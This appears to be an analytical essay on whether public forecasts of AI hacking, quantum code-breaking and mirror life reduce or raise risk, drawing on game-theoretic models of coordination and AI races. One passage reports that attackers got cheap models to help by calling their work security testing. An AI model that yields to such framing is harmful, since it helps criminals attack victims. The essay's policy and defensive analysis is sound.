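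Attackers have begun to automate more of their work. In May Google reported that criminals had used AI to build an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability. In November it described a system called exploit_agent, found on a server left open to the internet. The system compares popular website software before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an attack and launches it at sites still running the old version. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process with no human involved.

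The title of Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) overstates this evidence, and the post also promotes Google's own AI security products. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that the system's exploits had caused the thefts. The Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) reports that Google also forecast attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months, or by mid-February 2027.

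ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, has had more visible effects. Its developer put it online in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI reported that the attackers had taken the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. In another case, they used a cloud backup service to get into more than 2,250 customers' accounts. In some attacks, they controlled the target's systems less than three hours after choosing it.

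The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to circulate. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. In December they counted 8,427, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

This growth is consistent with publicity about ARTEX drawing in new users, but it could also have happened without publicity, because the kit was free and already spreading. The researchers counted internet addresses, so one person may appear several times, and some of the users may be security professionals. None of this evidence shows that any attacker acted because of the forecasts.

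### Why was there no bigger surge?

One possible reason is that attackers lacked the best models. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly connected it to low-cost Chinese models, partly because those models showed no safeguards when a user described the work as security testing. If restricted access held attacks back, that effect will last only until somebody releases a comparable model without safeguards. By Anthropic's forecast, that could happen as early as December 2026.

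Criminals can partly get round such restrictions by stealing access, though stolen access to a public model does not let them use Mythos. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes attackers who break into companies' cloud accounts, run up AI bills that sometimes exceed $100,000 in a day, and resell the access.

Investigators may also not have found the attacks yet. Google warns in its report on zero-days in 2025 that its counts can change as people discover past incidents. Bilge and Dumitras found that zero-day attacks took 312 days on average to come to light. At that average, a zero-day first used on the day of the Mythos announcement would come to light in February 2027, so the figures for 2026 can't rule out a hidden rise in zero-day attacks. Delayed discovery is less likely to hide a rise in attacks that use published flaws, because defenders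 already know what to look for.

Poor detection probably doesn't explain much of the gap for ordinary criminals. Google and the FBI both describe the new AI tools as noisy, meaning they create traffic that investigators can spot. But investigators are more likely to catch noisy tools than quiet ones, and a government's hackers could be using AI much more carefully. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam considered this possibility but thought it less likely, because so many security researchers are also using AI to search for zero-days.

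Another explanation is that attackers do not need more flaws. Google says the break-ins it describes rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, as they did before AI. An attacker with a faster tool can use one known flaw against more victims. In late August, four days after two flaws in office printing software became public, an attacker who was probably using AI used them to target hundreds of organisations, but those attacks add only two to a count of exploited flaws.

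Counting victims would be a better test, but the available figures are limited. Rapid7 found that ransomware incidents at government bodies in ten countries rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2026 to 55 in the third. Only 8% of the threat reports it tracked that quarter involved AI in the attack, and in the documented cases humans still chose the targets. A Rapid7 executive said that a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries "hasn't materialized".

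Finally, the forecasts may have helped prevent the harm they predicted, because owners who read them patched sooner. There is little evidence for or against this. Mosk measured the model's effect on software makers but not the warnings' effect on hospitals and small businesses, and could not observe whether users installed the patches. The most likely explanation for the calm is that attackers had limited access to the best models and could still make plenty of money from old weaknesses, and neither gives much reason to expect it to last.

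### Can attackers automate more freely than defenders?

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An AI system gets quick feedback on an attack, because the exploit either works or it doesn't. Defence often provides no such feedback, since a week without a breach may mean that the defences held or that nobody attacked.

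Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes, because a bad patch can shut down the system it was supposed to protect, while a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. Martin reports that Chismon advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and to keep improving their security in the traditional way meanwhile.

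Chismon's argument is much stronger for installing patches on a hospital's computers, where a mistake could interrupt treatment, than for a software maker searching its own code. The software maker gets the same clear signal as an attacker, because the model can confirm that a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it. That may be why Mythos found flaws so much faster than people could repair them. Attackers also face limits. Google found that their AI tools sometimes invent details and even targets.

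The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a similar view of the near term but were more hopeful about the longer term. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, they expect AI to favour attackers at first because it reduces the time and skill an attack requires. With enough investment, defenders could later use AI to search for flaws, detect intruders and repair systems continuously, rather than in occasional rounds of updates.

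The Academies' experts think restricting access to the most advanced models may give defenders more time, but security will eventually depend on building systems that can withstand attack. They also stress incentives. Early access to Mythos gave large software makers a reason to search their code for flaws and the means to do it. A small business that reads the Five Eyes statement learns that it has months to act, but it may lack the money to replace an old system and the staff to do the work.

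## What do warnings given years ahead achieve?

The Five Eyes agencies told organisations that they had months to prepare for AI hacking. Scientists have warned many years ahead about quantum computers that could break the encryption in everyday use, and about mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life.

Organisations can replace vulnerable encryption before a quantum computer can break it, which reduces the harm without changing when the computer arrives. Nobody has a comparable defence against mirror life, so the scientists who warned about it want to stop anyone from creating it.

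### Quantum computers and Mosca's inequality

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets over the internet, and digital signatures use similar mathematics to prove who sent a message. The most common methods rely on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. RSA uses the problem of finding the prime factors of a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography uses the discrete logarithm problem. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently.

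Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations need to change their encryption before such computers exist, and sooner still if their data must stay secret for a long time. Encryption Consulting's *Mapping Mosca's Theorem to Your Unique Q-Day Risk Timeline* gives the rule that now bears his name. Data are at risk if

X + Y > Z

Here X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption.

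Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 8 years, and a computer that can break the old encryption is forecast to arrive in 15 years. Since 10 + 8 is 18, the hospital is already three years late in starting to migrate. A record it sends with the old encryption in year 7 has to stay secret until year 17, two years after the computer arrives. Any record it sends between year 5 and year 8 could also be decrypted before its 10 years are up.

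If the forecast fell to 10 years, everything the hospital sent during the migration would be at risk. If it fell to 8 years, records from the past two years would also be at risk, and no migration could protect them. Most signatures are less urgent, because an attacker can't forge one until the computer exists.

The inequality treats Z as a single number, but a forecast is usually a range. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, puts the chance that such computers could exist within years at more than 10% but not more than 50%. He thinks that chance is enough to settle the matter for anyone who works in security. A hospital that plans around the most likely date would put its patients' records at considerable risk.

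### Why attackers store data they can't read

Encrypted data are at risk before a quantum computer can break the encryption because an attacker can copy them now and wait, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A late patch still stops later attacks, but new encryption can't protect data an attacker has already copied.

The forecast that gives the hospital a reason to migrate also makes stored data look more valuable to attackers. Suppose an attacker would have to spend $1,000 to store a company's traffic, and estimates a 5% chance of reading it while it is still useful. Storing it pays if the contents are worth more than $20,000. If a new forecast raises the attacker's estimate to 30%, that threshold falls to about $3,300.

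A spy agency would keep diplomatic messages worth millions with or without the forecast, so the forecast probably changes few decisions about the most sensitive data. It has more effect on data of middling value. The effect is still limited there, because early quantum computers would be scarce, and one that took a week to break each key could break only about 50 a year. It is hard to establish how much encrypted traffic is already being collected, because copying it does no visible damage until someone can read it.

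### How the estimates fell

Nobody knows when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist, but researchers can estimate how large it has to be. They measure its size in qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so the machine has to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit.

| Estimate | What the computer would break | Physical qubits | Time |
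|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA with 2,048-bit keys | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA with 2,048-bit keys | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic-curve keys | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes |

The 2019 figures come from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) made the same assumptions about the hardware, so the twentyfold fall in qubits came entirely from better methods. Part of the fall came from letting the computation run longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million for a week is 168 million. The lower qubit count still matters to a forecaster, because the first machine able to break a key will probably be small and slow.

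The 2026 estimate (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*) is for breaking elliptic-curve keys, not RSA keys. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller machine can break them. The estimate is nearly 20 times lower than earlier ones for elliptic-curve keys.

Estimates that assume more ambitious hardware are lower still. In one, fewer than 100,000 qubits could break RSA, but the machine would need connections between qubits that are much harder to build and would have to run for nearly a month. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of as few as 10,000 qubits for an elliptic-curve key, using a different type of hardware, and a forecast that the first such break will happen between 2027 and 2033.

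Existing machines are far smaller. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the March estimate is nearly 5,000 times that number.

Each RSA paper gave defenders a better idea of the threat and also contained a method that the next researcher could improve. Gidney's 2025 estimate built on a 2024 method that needed few qubits but about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, its most resource-intensive operations. Gidney reduced the number of these gates more than a hundredfold.

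### How organisations prepared

Cryptographers have developed post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods that they expect quantum computers not to break. NIST, the American standards agency, finalised its first post-quantum standards in 2024 after a large public process. These standards were a response to older warnings, since they came before the estimates of 2025 and 2026.

In a draft, NIST proposes to discourage the common strengths of RSA and elliptic-curve keys after 2030 and to forbid them after 2035. Other American guidance calls for new digital signatures in sensitive federal systems by 2031. The 2035 date is 20 years after Mosca's paper and 41 years after Shor's discovery.

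Replacing encryption takes years because so many systems use it. Engineers have to find each vulnerable method among decades of overlapping protocols, patches and faulty installations, then replace it (RSIS, 2023). Google has worked on the transition since 2016, according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026). It aims to migrate by 2029, according to *Google warns quantum computing may break bitcoin earlier than thought* (The Block, 2026). That would be 13 years after it started, even though Google has more engineers than almost anyone.

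Google's researchers had known about the more efficient attack on elliptic curves for most of a year before they announced it, so the 2029 target may reflect information that other organisations lacked.

Babbush and colleagues note that post-quantum encryption already protects some internet traffic, which limits what an attacker can usefully collect. Cryptocurrencies have adopted it more unevenly. A few small ones rely on it entirely, and Algorand, Solana and the XRP Ledger have tried it. The new methods need more storage and bandwidth, and Bitcoin's users have split over such changes before. Babbush and colleagues also find that the danger to cryptocurrencies is still growing, because developers keep adding features that depend on the old cryptography.

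Some bitcoin can't be moved to safer addresses because the owners have lost their keys. Up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoin, about a tenth of the bitcoin that can ever exist, may be dormant. In the break-even model above, these would be among the systems that owners can never fix, so a longer warning wouldn't protect them.

### An estimate without its method

Babbush and colleagues published the quantum computing resources their attack would need but withheld the circuits, the sequences of quantum operations that carry it out. They wanted defenders to know how close the danger was without showing attackers how to do it. If people overestimated the size of the quantum computer required, they might wait too long to migrate to quantum-resistant cryptography.

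The researchers published a zero-knowledge proof so that others could check the claim. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. They wrote a public program that tests a secret circuit on 9,024 inputs. The circuit must add points on an elliptic curve, which is the most computationally demanding step of the attack. The program also counts the circuit's qubits and operations and checks them against the claimed limits. It derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so the researchers could not simply choose easy ones. Software then turned the program's run into a short proof that anyone can verify.

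A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. Rare failures don't matter, because Shor's method still works if the circuit is right on most inputs. But the proof covers only the number of operations and logical qubits. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits depends on further assumptions about hardware, and the proof gives no evidence about when anyone will build the machine.

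Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) showed that the checking program had bugs. The security company forged a proof for a circuit with no Toffoli gates, and the original checker accepted it. One bug let the company hide operations from the count, and another let it erase qubits in a way no real quantum computer can. Google fixed the bugs, and its own estimate still stands. Readers who can't see a method have to trust the software that checks it, and Trail of Bits could find the errors only because Google had published that software.

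The secret lasted about two months, until *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described open circuits on 1 June with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. A cryptographer in the forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* had already called the original result "not so surprising", because earlier work used similar techniques.

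Gidney, who found the improvement and helped to write Google's paper, now thinks the team should have published openly. Their earlier papers contained the main ideas, so a reader could combine them. Announcing a secret solution also drew people to a small field and assured them that a solution existed. He says the paper led directly to a public contest to improve such circuits.

In the ECDSA.Fail contest, more than 100 people working with AI agents competed to design the circuit with the lowest score, calculated as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By late July their best score was about half that of Google's circuit, although the two circuits do slightly different jobs. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes another open design, which uses about 45% less counted work than the limits Google published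 for its faster circuit.

Publicity therefore led researchers to reduce the computing resources the attack needs, but they published their results and might have made the same improvements if Google had released its circuits. Withholding the circuits gained two months at most, which is little when migration takes years.

### The mirror life warning

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Such a bacterium can't evolve from ordinary life, but scientists might eventually build one.

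In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that mirror bacteria could escape many immune defences, because immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape. Most natural predators of bacteria might also fail to control them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

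They thought the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health in 2025, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) still gave that range. The range is too wide to show whether the warning changed the date by a year or two.

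The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published their warning partly because nobody had analysed the risks thoroughly, although others had raised them before. Progress in making mirror molecules and building artificial cells had also made the analysis more urgent. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risks were serious. They asked other scientists for evidence that their warning was wrong.

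They recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, denying it funding, and controlling a few key ingredients, such as a complete mirror genome. They asked for no new limits on work with mirror molecules that can't reproduce, which may be useful as medicines.

### What scientists and governments did next

Scientists responded quickly. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement at Asilomar in California that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. According to an article in Think Global Health, all work aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped, as far as its two authors knew.

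It is hard to be sure that the warning about mirror life has worked. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a RAND report, mentions that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. The summary doesn't give dates, so these may be the laboratories that have since given up that goal.

Conferences followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The kz24.news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The Danger of Mirror Life") reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences.

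The US National Academies began their own study of mirror life and have also issued a report on synthetic cells more broadly. Tucholski (2026) builds on that report in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, and argues that rules based on particular organisms or genetic sequences don't suit such cells well and that oversight should depend more on the cells' properties and use.

Governments have done much less. In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said that governments had "not yet articulated policy responses". Restraint therefore still depends mainly on scientists' promises and funders' choices.

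### Could the warning backfire?

The warning could create an attention hazard by telling someone who wants to cause mass death about an organism that might be impossible to stop. The two authors mention that an extremist group could pursue mirror bacteria. Journalists, including Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, have since brought the idea to a much wider audience.

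One reply is that almost nobody could act on the idea yet. James Smith, one of the Science authors, told 80,000 Hours that estimates put the cost of creating mirror life from today's technology at $500 million to $1 billion. The scientists best placed to build it had harmless motives, and a private warning to a few of them would not have reached later researchers or funders. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that people can avoid the threat only if they have common knowledge of it. RAND's strategy calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials and skills are available around the world.

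These replies are strong for now, but the cost will probably fall, and readers may remember the idea when it does. The authors expect that once any mirror bacterium exists, someone with moderate training could remove its safeguards. Publicity therefore makes most sense if people use the time to keep the technical steps difficult. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would be one way to do that.

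Another objection is that the warning overstates the danger. No one has observed a mirror bacterium. According to kz24.news, British scientific advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. It would also find fewer usable nutrients.

Adamala and colleagues reply that many common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and that even a mirror bacterium with few hosts could do irreversible harm. They don't claim that a catastrophe is certain. Their argument depends more on the small benefits of making a living mirror cell. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one, so science loses relatively little by waiting, even if the warning is wrong.

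According to the paper, evolution or human error could defeat safeguards such as making the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, and anyone who wanted to could remove such safeguards. Antibiotics might protect some people, and resistant crops might protect some fields, but no one could treat every forest and ocean. Scientists can test parts of the argument safely by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, so they can get better evidence without building the organism.

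### Where early warning led to delay

The new encryption standards required long notice because cryptographers needed years to propose methods and try to break each other's. But the long notice also let organisations put off preparing. A company that read in 2019 that an attacker would need 20 million qubits could reasonably have decided to wait, but by 2025 the estimate had fallen to a twentieth of that. A reassuring early forecast can do harm if readers don't check whether it has been revised.

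Mirror life research was easy to stop because the warning came early. No company sold mirror bacteria, and only a few scientists had made creating them a long-term goal. If a laboratory had already spent ten years and $500 million on the work, its staff and funders would have had far more reason to dispute the warning. But the halt has probably prevented very little so far, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by 2026 anyway. Its value depends on whether scientists maintain it for decades, including those who were children when the warning appeared.

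A single laboratory that builds mirror life can undo everyone else's restraint, whereas a bank that replaces its encryption protects its customers even if other banks do nothing. If 20 laboratories became able to build mirror life and each had an independent 1% chance of ignoring the warning, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%. RAND therefore advises the United States to work with rival scientific powers, especially China, and warns that an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent.

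## How can a public forecast make attackers or rivals move together?

A gang that reads a newspaper article about cheap AI hacking tools learns about the tools, and also that other gangs, police forces and laboratories have probably read the same article. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can change what people do even when they learn little new about the technology, because they often care about what others will do.

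### Why people rely so heavily on public news

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of people who each choose an action, such as a start date for a project. Each person wants the action to suit the facts but also to be close to what the others choose. Everyone has two pieces of information, both with random errors. One is a private signal that nobody else sees, and the other is a public signal that is common knowledge.

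Let a be the precision of the public signal (one divided by the variance of its error), b the precision of each private signal, and r the importance of matching the others, from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own action, each person gives the public signal a weight of

a ÷ (a + b(1 − r))

and gives the rest of the weight to the private signal. If both signals are equally precise (a = b = 1) and nobody cares about matching, the public signal gets half the weight. If r is 0.8, it gets 0.83.

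Suppose a gang wants to hire staff in time for a new hacking tool. Its own contacts expect the tool in month 24, but a public forecast gives month 12. If both are equally reliable, the gang's best estimate is month 18. It then has to guess what other gangs expect. Those gangs' contacts probably suggest about month 18 on average, and the gangs have all read the public forecast, so their average estimate will be about month 15. They will think that the others expect about month 13.5. Each round of guessing gets closer to month 12, because the forecast is the only information that all the gangs share. With r at 0.8, the gang prepares for month 14.

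The forecast also brings the gangs' plans closer together. If one gang's contacts say month 18 and another's say month 30, the gangs will prepare 12 months apart without a forecast. After a forecast of month 12, they would prepare for months 15 and 21 if they cared only about getting the date right, and for months 13 and 15 if they also wanted to match each other's timing. A forecast of month 36 would also bring their plans closer together, but would delay them.

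Giving a public signal so much weight also magnifies its errors. If a forecast predicts a date 12 months too late, it delays the average plan by six months when nobody cares about matching, and by ten months when r is 0.8. This could do a lot of damage if software makers and hospitals plan around one another's timetables. Morris and Shin mention that Australia began to report its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly because errors in the monthly figures were making markets too volatile. A forecaster could also wait for better data, but defenders would lose lead time.

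People can overreact to a public signal and still end up closer to the truth than they would without it. With r at 0.8, the formula implies that the signal leaves them further from the truth only if it is less than 60% as precise as their private information. If r is 0.5 or less, this never happens. A critique with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that the model favours transparency.

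A public forecast may lead attackers to all be ready at about the same time. This is more worrying than any bad plans they make because of the forecast, since bad planning by criminals is not a concern for society.

### When attackers need company

Some attacks succeed only if enough people join in. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) studied speculators who sell a currency that a government is trying to hold at a fixed value. The speculators profit if enough of them sell to make the government give up, and otherwise lose their trading costs. When everyone knows exactly how strong the government's position is, there can be two stable outcomes: either everyone attacks because they expect the others to, or nobody does. The depositors in Merton's bank faced a similar pair of outcomes.

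Morris and Shin proved that only one outcome is possible if each speculator's information about the government's position contains a small private error. That outcome depends on the government's position, how much money speculators have and the cost of trading.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 gangs could attack one country's hospitals, and emergency teams can contain the attacks unless 60 or more happen at once. Each attack costs a gang $30,000 and earns $100,000 if the teams are overwhelmed, or nothing otherwise. If every gang knows all this, there are two stable outcomes: either all of them attack or none do.

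Suppose each gang has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how many attacks the teams can handle. An undecided gang can't tell whether most other gangs have higher or lower estimates than its own, so it has to treat every number of attackers from 0 to 100 as about equally likely. If it takes 60 gangs to overwhelm the teams, the chance that enough will attack is 40%. The expected earnings are then $40,000, which is more than the $30,000 cost of an attack, so the gang attacks. If it takes 80 gangs, the expected earnings are only $20,000 and the gang stays out. Gangs therefore attack if it takes fewer than about 70 of them to overwhelm the teams. Doubling the cost of an attack to $60,000 lowers that number to 40.

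A public forecast can undo this result. Morris and Shin note in their later paper that there is a single outcome only if private information is accurate enough relative to public information. If every gang trusts a detailed public report on how many attacks the teams can handle, both outcomes may become possible again. The report could then set off an attack that no gang would have started alone, or it could leave all of them waiting.

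Attackers sometimes benefit when others attack too. Many simultaneous attacks can overload emergency teams and police, which makes each attacker less likely to be caught. A popular tool also attracts more people to improve it and sell services for it.

More often, criminals compete. A company that has just paid one ransom has less money for another, stolen card numbers fetch less when more are on sale, and the first gang to use a secret flaw may alert the software maker and make the flaw useless to the rest. Gangs that want to avoid one another have a negative r, which Morris and Shin did not consider. Extending their formula to r = −0.8 gives the public signal a weight of only 0.36. A forecast that one kind of target will soon be easy to attack may then persuade some gangs to look elsewhere.

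If the first attacker instead gets most of the money, each gang wants to attack shortly before the others. A public date can then cause a rush even though every gang would prefer to attack alone. Attackers who know of a secret flaw can rush in the same way to use it before AI can find it. A surge of attacks after a forecast therefore wouldn't show that the attackers had wanted to act together. What other attackers have read hardly matters to a lone attacker with a biological weapon.

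### News about a rival's position

Laboratories and states usually want to get ahead of their rivals rather than match them. A forecast can change what they believe about a rival's position, when a prize will be available, or how dangerous the technology is, and these changes in belief can have opposite effects.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to study how information about teams' positions affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI either works, with probability s, or causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

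If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a losing team as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter rivals have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, and both know these numbers. If the leader takes full precautions, its score is 0.5, and the other team can beat it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.9. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, but it can stop at 0.1, because the other team would then have to give up all precautions to draw level, which would guarantee a disaster. With its safety at 0.1, the leader wins, but the chance of disaster is 90%.

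If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, it could not catch up even by skipping all precautions, so the leader would choose full safety. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.75 in both cases, with a 25% chance of disaster. Public knowledge of both teams' capabilities therefore makes a close race much more dangerous and an unequal one much safer.

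The overall risk depends on how often each case occurs. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher μ means capability differences tend to be larger than anything a team can gain by cutting safety.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
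| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "curse of too much information". In their model, ignorance is always safest, and public knowledge is usually the most dangerous when enmity is high. With private information, the winner takes risks only if every team is weak, because strong teams choose to be careful, whereas with public information the winner takes risks if the top two teams are close in capability. When both enmity and μ are low, however, making capabilities public can reduce the risk.

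The model assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, not enmity, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. For two equal states, cutting safety by 0.1 raises one state's chance of winning from 50% to 88% if m is 20, but only to 55% if m is 2. In a less decisive race, a state that learns it is level with its rival therefore gains little by taking more risk. A weak state that knows only its own capability reduces its risk more slowly as decisiveness falls.

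With public knowledge, some states also learn that they are far apart in capability, so they compete less. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

Even then, the difference can be small. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues correspond to unlimited decisiveness. For the same values, they give a chance of disaster of about 49.5% whether information is private or public. If μ is 2, the risk is 30% with private information and 38% with public information. The curse therefore depends on both how much capability matters and how decisive the race is.

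Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, for example because both states test their weapons. Each state then relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own.

These results don't apply directly to forecasts, because both models assume that everyone learns everyone's present capability exactly. A forecast that "somebody" will soon have a hacking tool reveals almost nothing about who is ahead. A laboratory's forecast about its own next model reveals more, if rivals believe it. Anthropic's estimate that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months is closer still to what the models assume, because it described the gap itself. Whether a gap of that size encourages a rival that is behind to give up or to cut corners depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured for AI.

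The models also don't include time. They show how carefully the winner builds the technology, so they concern the harm it does more directly than when it arrives. Concluding that a forecast also makes the technology arrive sooner requires assuming that cutting safety saves time overall. That is plausible if testing delays a release, but less so if careless work leads to accidents and repairs.

### Can rivals see one another stop?

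In both of those models, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the other does. Real companies can watch one another and slow down when others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked what would make such a pause possible.

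In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both stop, that risk disappears and they keep the profits from what they have built.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it and want to stop too, so neither has a reason to go on.

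Slow detection weakens this logic, because a firm that stops loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival finds out. If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by stopping alone. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so endless racing is not inevitable.

The paper's worked example suggests that endless racing can be an equilibrium only if news of a stop travels very slowly, taking more than 15 years on average to arrive if one unit of time is a year. On that scale, a disaster would arrive after about a year of racing on average. A safe future is worth ten years of current profits and racing forever is worth only 1.2, so even a modest chance that the rival will follow in time makes it worthwhile to stop.

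The result changes if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped travels slowly, both firms may still keep to an agreed stopping date, because continuing until each had proof of this would mean a long period of danger.

Faster news makes this kind of cheating less risky. When the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, a firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and because both firms do this, neither stops. When it falls below about seven months, stopping first is worth the risk, because a willing rival will probably follow before disaster strikes. Between those two delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

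Greater transparency can therefore undermine restraint before it helps, but only under narrow conditions. With the example's other values held fixed, this happens only if each firm thinks there is a chance of roughly 7% to 12% that its rival is willing to stop. If firms think the chance is higher, faster news never removes the possibility of stopping.

A forecast can change how much firms trust each other. In the same example, suppose news that a rival has stopped takes a year to arrive on average. If firms think the chance that a rival is willing to stop is below about 11%, every equilibrium is then a race to disaster. A respected report that a competitor "will" build the technology by 2028 could lower that perceived chance from 15% to 8%, although its author may have just assumed that nobody would try to negotiate. A forecast of what the competitor would do if others stopped would avoid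 this mistake.

Another paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster can strike only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but "pacing" is, in which firms that are level keep in step with safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria.

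They then suppose that rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly races can build a lead before the other responds. If safety research moves at 60% of full speed, a firm racing in secret gains 0.4 months of progress for every month of delay. A three-month delay gives it a lead of just over a month, and a one-year delay gives it nearly five months.

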